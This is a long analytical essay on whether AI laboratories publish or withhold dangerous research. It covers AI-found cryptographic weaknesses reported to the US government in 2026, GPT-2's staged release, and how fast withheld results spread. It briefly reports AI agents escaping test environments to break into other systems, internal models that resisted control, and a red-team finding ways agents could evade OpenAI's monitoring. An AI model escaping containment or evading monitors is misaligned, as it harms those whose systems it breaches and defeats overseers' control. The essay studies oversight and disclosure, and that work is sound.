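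Companies do sometimes disclose embarrassing results. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Anthropic then stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These disclosures are limited evidence of openness, because the break-ins involved other people's computers and the companies may have doubted that they could keep them secret. A worrying result from a purely internal experiment would be much easier to hide.

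Companies also have a new reason to worry about the consequences of a flaw becoming known. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive talked to American officials, and the government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Sherwood News. Anthropic, which played down the flaw, had to switch both models off for everyone, and they didn't return until July. Governments should be able to act on serious flaws, but if a single report can take a company's best products off the market for weeks, its managers will think harder before letting their own researchers publish similar findings.

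Giving the decision to a government agency wouldn't necessarily help. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and an outside partner. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. The agency never published the study, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

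## What happens when corporate research is never published?

Publication norms take effect when somebody tries to publish. NeurIPS reviewers, arXiv moderators and even DeepMind's managers rule on papers that researchers want to release. If nobody proposes to publish a company's discovery, none of these people has a decision to make. The discovery may never become a paper. It could be a change to a training program, a set of test results, or a model that only employees use.

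A method kept inside one company spreads more slowly than one posted on arXiv, and anyone who wants to misuse it must first rediscover or steal it. But outsiders can't check whether the work is correct, how dangerous it is, or whether the company has a good reason to withhold it.

Two sets of cryptography findings from late 2026 allow a fairly direct comparison. Anthropic showed one set to outside experts and then published it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the other to the US government but withheld it from publication.

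### The lattice papers

Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems too hard for an eavesdropper's computer to solve. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve some of these problems. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Several of them rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the sender hides a message by moving slightly away from a grid point, and an eavesdropper without the key can't work out which point it was.

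On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately sent results about lattices it had found with AI to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), cryptographers who assess such findings. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the most prominent result was an attack on "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern makes them efficient. The attack would need a large quantum computer.

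The difficulty of the attack depends mainly on the size of each block in the pattern, *n*, and the number of blocks, *k*. For a fixed *k*, the attack takes roughly *n* to the power of log *n* steps. Ignoring constants, that is 2⁶⁴ steps when *n* is 256 and 2¹⁰⁰ when *n* is 1,024. If the work grew exponentially, the same fourfold increase in *n* would raise it from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶ steps. Designers who made the blocks larger would therefore gain much less security than they expected.

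The NIST standards instead gain strength by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256, and the computation needed for the attack rises steeply with each block. CIRG estimated that an attacker would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits, to break even the smallest versions. The older attacks need much less computation, but even they are far out of reach. The cryptographers expected somebody to improve the new attack, but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography.

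Anthropic published the papers and CIRG published its assessment on 30 November. Readers got both the mathematics and an outside estimate of the danger, so any cryptographer who disagreed with the estimate could redo it.

Some rumours spread during the private fortnight. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, recounts that *Nature* speculated on 26 November about a devastating breakthrough, and that people who found CIRG's new website took its existence as a bad sign. But the rumours about lattices soon ended because the papers were out within days.

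Anthropic still controlled this process. It chose the first readers and the release date, and posted the results on GitHub without waiting for a journal. The cryptographers could comment publicly on the work, but they couldn't have blocked its release.

### The weaknesses that stayed secret

The other findings became public only in outline, over five days.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography "currently in use". After consulting the companies, the officials judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, on the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies backed the call.

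These two messages can both be right, although they sounded contradictory. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. A message sent today may need to stay secret for ten years, so even a weakness that nobody can exploit yet is a reason to hurry.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. The British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals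 to be able to use it.

NIST also put out a short statement that day. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice papers. The statement doesn't seem to have addressed the secret findings.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also moved up their own switch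 to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

They also announced that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Withholding the methods is easy to defend, but withholding the dates is harder to justify, because without them nobody outside can judge whether the report to the government was prompt or how long the public waited for a warning. It is also unclear from the statement whether the companies found the same weaknesses.

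The government issued a reassurance alongside the companies'. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained." It describes the coordinated statements as an attempt to avoid repeating the confusion of the previous days, when even security experts had struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

On 6 December, news reports added that the government had asked the laboratories to stop looking. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials privately since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

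VandeHei wasn't sure that all the companies had agreed to pause, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the sources said that Anthropic had been holding off since October. Google's cryptography research reportedly nearly stopped in November.

The sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and make companies limit what their customers could do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA hadn't answered Reuters, but it later disputed the reports of a requested pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

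### What secrecy bought, and what it cost

The benefit in this case was probably large. Like a software flaw, a mathematical weakness in deployed cryptography can be fixed, but switching to something else takes years. Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. If the companies had published their methods in the autumn, attackers would have had a long time to use them before most of the world's computers had switched.

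This benefit has limits. Every rival laboratory learned from the announcements that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them. Theft is another risk. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. And if the method gets out in 2030, an adversary can use it on messages it recorded in 2026, even if everyone has upgraded since then.

The table compares what outsiders received in the two cases.

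| | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the work first | Cryptographers whom Anthropic chose | The US government |
| What the public received | The mathematics | The bare news and general reassurance |
| Who assessed the danger in public | Named cryptographers, with reasons | Governments and the companies, without details |
| Who can check that assessment | Anyone with the expertise | Only people with access to the secret |
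| Who decided what to disclose | Anthropic | The companies, in consultation with the government |

The weaknesses are not seriously in doubt, since two governments and two competing companies have confirmed them and all four have started acting on them. But outsiders have no way to judge how severe they are. A bank with several systems to upgrade can't tell from the phrase "no immediate threat" which one to upgrade first.

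Some organisations knew more than others. In a post that Tsai quotes, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal", but that it couldn't yet share all the details. Others tried to infer the secret from officials' recommendations. Soghoian worries that people who panic without good information will rush their upgrades, which costs more than a planned change and can take down important systems.

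Cryptographers also lose out when an attack is withheld, because a new kind of attack teaches designers what to avoid, as the lattice papers did for structured lattices. Laboratories could partly remedy this by sharing what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they put into each, as CIRG has requested. A record of failed attacks would give defenders some grounds for confidence and would usually help attackers much less than a successful method. The joint statement says that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, but not how hard the companies tried to break them.

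### Who had leverage

No journal or conference had any influence over this research because the companies submitted nothing. The first condition for leverage, that the work must reach the institution, therefore failed, and the second, timing, never arose. A specialist cryptography conference could probably have met the third by finding reviewers who recognised the risk, but it had no paper to send them. Refusing to publish the work would also have made no difference, since the companies were already withholding it.

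The NSA did much better. It learned of the findings before publication and had experts who could understand them. If the reports are right, its request was enough to stop further research at three of the world's leading AI companies. In 1981 the agency had to settle for a review that cryptographers were free to ignore.

The difference is probably due largely to how few companies are involved. An agency can talk to three laboratories much more easily than to every university mathematician, and those laboratories have reasons to listen. Anthropic, for example, might feel pressure to comply with even a polite request after the government forced it to withdraw two models in June.

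The NSA's leverage was still limited because it depended on the companies telling the agency what they had found. The proposed "first look" would make up for that limit. It would also move the decision from the paper stage to the research stage, earlier than any conference could.

One reason for the NSA to have this power is its unusual expertise. VandeHei, who calls the approach smart and proactive, thinks no other federal agency could handle an encryption crisis. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, and weaknesses that other countries don't know about help it do that. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. It counts somewhat in the NSA's favour that in December it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. An agency that mainly wanted other countries to keep using weak cryptography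 would probably not have done that.

### Withholding a result and stopping the work

The argument over the pause has sometimes confused keeping a result secret with stopping the research that would produce it. A company can keep its results secret and still continue the research.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports the first and opposes the second. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Nobody can simply prove that an attack on a cryptographic system will never exist, so people come to trust a system after experts have tried for years to break it and failed. An AI that finds attacks speeds up this testing. Goldwasser argues that those who discover a threat to systems in use should disclose it carefully and give others time to respond. But they should keep looking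 for attacks, because mathematics doesn't stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, and adversaries won't stop.

Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their joint statement. The two companies added that finding weaknesses before releasing a model gives defenders time to act.

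The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. An adversary can't steal a discovery that hasn't been made, and a laboratory with weak security might do the adversary's research for it. Whether this justifies a pause depends on how far behind the adversary is. Reuters' sources mentioned some estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and one source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. On those figures, a long pause would give up most of the lead in exchange for protection against theft. A pause looks better if the gap is much wider or the laboratories are very easy to steal from.

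Reuters reported other objections to the proposed rules. Some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or keep them out of the most important research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government, saying on a podcast that code-breaking was a special case and that officials were right to decide how the work was done and who saw it. His position is a little inconsistent with the statement his company had just signed, which cited Goldwasser to argue against slowing research.

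The reported pause also didn't stop every publication. Anthropic released the lattice papers at the end of November, well after the pause reportedly began. The public reports don't explain why, but perhaps the government didn't mind, or had asked only about cryptography already in use.

Knodel is more concerned with how everyone else should behave. She advises people to wait for the disclosure before commenting, saying that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate." She also advises them to remember that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break a deployed system, and to listen to independent cryptographers and standards bodies. Cryptographers plan for their algorithms to become obsolete, so news that one is weaker than expected needn't be a catastrophe.

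This was excellent advice about the lattice papers, because people who ignored the rumours for a few days got the full mathematics and a sober assessment of it. The advice is harder to follow for the withheld weaknesses. Knodel wrote on 3 December, before the companies announced that they were withholding their methods, and there is still no publication date. The independent cryptographers can't fill the gap either. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, instead of the NSA, to speak publicly for the government.

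One compromise is to keep the method secret but let a few named outsiders read it and publish their judgement of how serious it is and which upgrades are most urgent. CIRG did something similar for the lattice papers, and the government could clear some of the same people for this review. These experts might leak the method, and even a careful judgement would reveal a little more to attackers. But the public would get an assessment from people who neither found the weaknesses nor work for the agency that wants them kept secret.

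### Who can see inside a laboratory

The cryptographic weaknesses are an unusually visible example of unpublished research. The companies and the government had to announce something because millions of organisations need to change their systems. A laboratory that finds a much cheaper way to train a model has no need to mention it, because nobody else has to do anything in response.

Companies can also keep the models behind such discoveries hidden. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in tests. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. That would prevent customers from misusing them, but employees and their AI agents could still use them for research. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal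 doesn't make it safe.

The NSA sees some unpublished corporate research. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It may well prevent some harm, but it adds another decision that outsiders can't check.

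State laws give outsiders a little more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

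These duties apply to incidents and general plans, and the cryptographic findings were neither, since they came from a test the companies ran successfully. SB 53 does cover some internal activity, because large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But those summaries disclose much less than the research itself would, and they go to officials instead of the public. Illinois will go further under a new law that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

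Evaluators who work inside the companies can see much more than a state official reading a form. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR employees to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

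OpenAI has similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

There is already evidence that this kind of access is useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models. A conference reviewer could not have found this gap, since OpenAI would have had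 no reason to put it in a paper.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Who can limit it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | A company's general plans | The company, which writes them | Individual findings |
| Incident reports | Notice to the state | The company, which must first recognise an incident | Discoveries from a test that went as planned |
| METR at Anthropic | Reports from people with staff-like access | Anthropic, through narrow redactions | Whatever the evaluators don't examine |
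| Four assessors at OpenAI | Independent reports within an agreed scope | OpenAI, through redactions and requested delays | Work outside the scope |
| The NSA's private talks | What officials choose to announce | The government and the companies | Anything the companies don't mention |

The power to redact matters most for dual-use findings. An evaluator who learned of a serious cryptographic weakness would rightly have to leave out the method. But the company could probably justify removing most of the surrounding evidence too, since that might also help an attacker. The final report could then confirm that a risk exists without giving readers enough evidence to judge it, much like the December statements. Evaluators also need a company's agreement to do the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed such agreements, but a company that dislikes scrutiny can decline to.

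None of these arrangements gives outsiders a right to know that a particular finding exists, or why a company is withholding it. They also provide no check on ordinary research. A cheaper training method, for example, isn't a safety incident and may fall outside an evaluator's scope.

Companies could fill part of this gap by keeping a dated register of the research they withhold for safety reasons and showing it to their evaluators. Each entry would need only the general subject, the reason for withholding the work, and a date for reconsidering that decision. For the most sensitive work, a company could give the evaluators a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, as Anthropic did publicly for the flaws that its Mythos model found. Once the company published the document, anyone could check how long it had waited. Nobody can check this for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported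 "promptly".

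## How long can a withheld result be kept from spreading?

A company that withholds a result controls only its own copy. Other people can make the same discovery, usually at a lower cost each year. OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 is still the best-documented attempt, because OpenAI publicly explained each step and several people who could have undone its decision publicly explained their own choices.

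### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more in plausible English, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing messages.

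OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse in between.

| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | Who else had something similar |
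|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners received the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups with their own copies |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers had released larger models |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected them. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers called the February decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

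In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 using free computing time from Google. He intended to publish it within weeks, which would have ended the plan, but changed his mind after OpenAI staff and others talked to him. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but reasoned that somebody would eventually build a system that was, and that the field should have safety norms in place by then. His copy also turned out to perform worse than the original.

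Other developers also limited their releases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. At first, the team gave the larger versions only to researchers who asked. In August, OpenAI reported that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size.

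Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a replica, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They wanted to show how easily a malicious group could do the same, which would make partial publication futile (Shevlane and Dafoe, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, 2020). Salesforce then published its own text generator in full and without delay. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had earlier criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. He now conceded that they were, but argued that this made openness more important because defenders needed the tools too.

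OpenAI's decision kept a model of this size off the public internet for about six months. For part of that time, the delay depended on the goodwill of people who could have published their own models.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. That isn't very reassuring, because anyone who downloaded a smaller version could have written spam on their own computer without OpenAI finding out. The lack of evidence also doesn't settle whether the fear was exaggerated or the delay helped. A survey by Cornell researchers suggests that the last stage of the delay mattered little. People gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already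 public.

### Why OpenAI could hold GPT-3 for longer

People who downloaded GPT-2 could keep and copy the model file. GPT-3 customers instead sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, so the company could turn applicants away, monitor what customers did and cut them off. It could also set different rules for different uses and change them as it learned, which Shevlane counts among the strengths of this arrangement.

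GPT-3 was also far too expensive for two students to copy. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Shevlane calls this cost barrier a "compute moat".

OpenAI withheld the GPT-3 model but published the method. The GPT-3 paper described the model's design and the mixture of training data, and its main finding was that a familiar approach worked much better at a larger scale. Any organisation with enough money could try to build a similar model. Huawei described a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 preprint.

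Everyone else waited longer for a model of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped to found, published smaller models with a similar design. The first model of that size that anyone could download was probably BLOOM, which a large research collaboration led by Hugging Face released in July 2022, about 26 months after the GPT-3 preprint. The equivalent gap for GPT-2 was six months.

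### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Delay is pointless if publishing would help defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe set out what this depends on.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its findings themselves or heard about them from each other anyway. They also gain little if they can't use the findings, perhaps because they don't read research or can't afford the equipment. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

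Each part of a release helps different groups. A new idea mostly helps strong groups that were already close to finding it. Code helps weaker groups, since experts could write their own from the paper. Model weights help people who can't pay for training.

Publishing a result helps defenders only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can use it. Somebody also has to look for a fix, an effective fix has to exist, and the people at risk have to adopt it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Defenders can do even less about nuclear weapons, since a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour protect itself.

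Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by saying that another would do so anyway. This is a good rule for choosing a norm, but a laboratory also needs to know how long withholding a result will delay its spread, which depends on what its rivals are doing.

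The model covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. A paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worth publishing for its medical or economic benefits.

### Why software security is a poor guide

OpenAI called its GPT-2 policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a computer security practice also called coordinated disclosure. Gokaslan objected that several months was too long to withhold the model, because people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month.

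Disclosure works well for ordinary software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects people less.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits social habits, which are harder to patch than software. In one early case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited employees' habit of recognising their boss by voice, which is useful and cannot be fixed with a software update.

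Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that software for detecting AI output will solve the problem. Grover's developers found that when they first filtered the model's articles with a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. A bank that wanted to catch fake voices might have to monitor its calls, and it would flag some genuine customers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

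Events since 2020 mostly support Shevlane and Dafoe. Fraudsters still clone voices, and arXiv's cap on submissions, a defence against machine-written papers, also restricted honest authors. Detection has done somewhat better than Shevlane and Dafoe feared where a gatekeeper can demand more evidence. The NeurIPS position-paper chairs, for example, could ask authors for version histories when a detector's score was doubtful, but the victim of a phone fraud can't demand such evidence.

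The analogy can fail even when the target is software, as it does with Anthropic's Mythos model. Programmers can patch the flaws Mythos finds, but nearly all were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, and patching them doesn't stop another model from finding more. The cryptographic weaknesses that two companies withheld in December 2026 are also digital, yet replacing the affected systems will take years. How quickly a remedy can reach the people exposed to a weakness may matter more than whether the weakness is digital or social.

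### How fast replication gets cheaper

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on computing to produce a dangerous model and then withholds it. Few criminals have $10 million, but many could find $100,000. How long will it take for the cost of producing a similar model to fall that far?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a replication that would cost $10 million at first would cost $100,000 after about 2.6 years (log 100 / log 6).

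The answer depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until it costs $1 million | Time until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |

These figures assume that hardware prices stay the same. If the price of a given amount of computing also fell by 30% a year, the 2.6 years would shrink to about 2.1.

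The calculation rests on several other assumptions. The rate has to stay constant and apply to this particular model, but it is an average, and some abilities may get cheaper much more slowly. The $10 million covers only computing, so someone who also has to pay for scarce data, skilled staff or several failed attempts will spend more. The attacker must also know roughly what to build and have access to the better algorithms. That access is less certain now that leading companies withhold many of theirs. Outsiders' costs would fall more slowly if every laboratory kept its efficiency gains secret, but much less so if only one did.

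GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how fast the cost of reproducing a model falls without much help from new algorithms. The Brown students put the cost of their copy at $50,000 in 2019. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported reproducing the full-size model for $672. He stayed fairly close to the original design, so the drop of roughly 2.4-fold a year came mainly from better hardware and more efficient code.

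The price matters only to people who can't yet afford it. A rival company with $10 million to spare could start today, and would be delayed only if it didn't know the method or hadn't thought of the goal.

### Two laboratories, ten days

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that many short conditions all hold. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst cases. Computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

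*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October, and Anthropic published its refutation the next day, describing the two results as independent and concurrent. OpenAI had also given its proof to a group of specialists that included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who formulated the hypothesis, according to *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026).

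If Anthropic had decided on 16 October to keep the result secret forever, the secret would have lasted ten days.

Neither refutation is dangerous. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough for a computer to hold. The faster part begins only with inputs of around 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The case is therefore useful evidence about timing, but not about harm. Publication also let other people improve on the work quickly. Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that there was a simpler refutation by 28 November.

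One pair of discoveries doesn't prove that secrets in AI generally last ten days, because outsiders notice when two laboratories announce the same result but don't hear about a result that one laboratory found and kept. Still, the coincidence probably wasn't pure luck. The two companies have models of similar ability and can try them on the same famous problems, so when one company's model becomes able to solve a problem, the other's is likely to be able to solve it too.

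Even a rumour can start a rival's search. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems worth $1 million each. They set a new internal model to work on the others. A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. Sam Altman said of the rumour, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

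Whether OpenAI learned more than a rumour is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a closely related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their approach and adopted it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's proof followed a similar method, which two other mathematicians had developed. OpenAI denied using Buckmaster and Alpöge's prompts or proofs. It said it hadn't accessed their data for this purpose, but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

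If OpenAI's account is right, a well-funded competitor achieved the result within a week of learning only that it was possible. If Buckmaster is right instead, the secret leaked through people or software. Either way, a laboratory that wants a long delay also has to keep the result's existence secret.

### How a withheld result gets out

Some competitors don't need to rediscover anything because they can use *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by one of GPT-3's successors. The project cost less than $600, and in the team's small comparison, Alpaca's answers were about as good as the original model's. The test used short instructions, so it doesn't show that Alpaca could do everything the original could. But a controlled interface doesn't prevent people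 from copying at least some of what a model does.

Distillation works only on models that people can query, so a model that stays inside the company is safe from it, and one restricted to a few partners is much safer than one open to the public. Anthropic's security products, which return only a patch or an alert, also give anyone trying to copy the model far less to train on.

Staff also take secrets with them when they leave. Researchers who move from DeepMind to OpenAI or Anthropic can't lawfully take the code, but they remember what worked and what failed. Knowing what failed can save a new employer months of experiments. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop someone from joining a competitor. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much knowledge spreads this way.

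A delay ends most abruptly when a developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, because everyone else can then download it for free. The $100,000 calculation applies only if each attacker has to pay for their own copy. Given how closely Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed the best closed models, half a year is a more realistic estimate than 2.6 years for how long hacking ability can be kept from spreading.

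Sharing weights with selected people is risky for the same reason. In February 2023, Meta offered a model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. The Stanford team built Alpaca by training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model whose weights had never been released. The result was a cheap substitute for that model.

### When a delay is worth having

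A delay is most valuable when defenders have a fix and can install it before attackers catch up. Suppose defenders start repairs at once and work at a steady rate, securing the last vulnerable system after *F* months, and attackers get the method after *L* months. With no delay, the average system would be exposed for *F*/2 months. With a lead of *L* months, a share 1 − *L*/*F* of the systems is still unrepaired when attacks begin, and those systems are exposed for an average of (*F* − *L*)/2 months. Average exposure across all systems is therefore (1 − *L*/*F*)² of what it would be without the delay.

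The table applies this to a six-month lead. The repair times are illustrative.

| Weakness | Time to repair everything | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A single software flaw | 3 months | All of it |
| A large backlog of flaws | 12 months | 75% |
| Widely used cryptography | 4 years | 23% |
| People trusting a familiar voice | No complete fix | None; the harm only starts later |

A ten-day lead would avoid only about 5% of the exposure from the backlog of flaws. But the first days or weeks of a delay can do more good than the formula implies if defenders repair hospital and bank systems before less important ones. The formula also assumes that defenders know what to repair. If a laboratory hides a flaw from them too, the delay achieves nothing unless they find the flaw some other way.

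For a general training method there is usually nothing to repair. A delay could still help if somebody used the time to write a law, train the police or warn the public. OpenAI hoped for something like this when it held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months, and the delay did produce useful research. But OpenAI's best detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

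Delays also force honest researchers to wait for the work or pay to repeat it, and a company can use the delay to get ahead. A laboratory should therefore decide in advance what it wants people to do during the delay, and publish once they have done it or once equivalent copies are freely available. OpenAI didn't quite follow this rule in 2019. Larger models had been public since August, but it withheld the full GPT-2 until November because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

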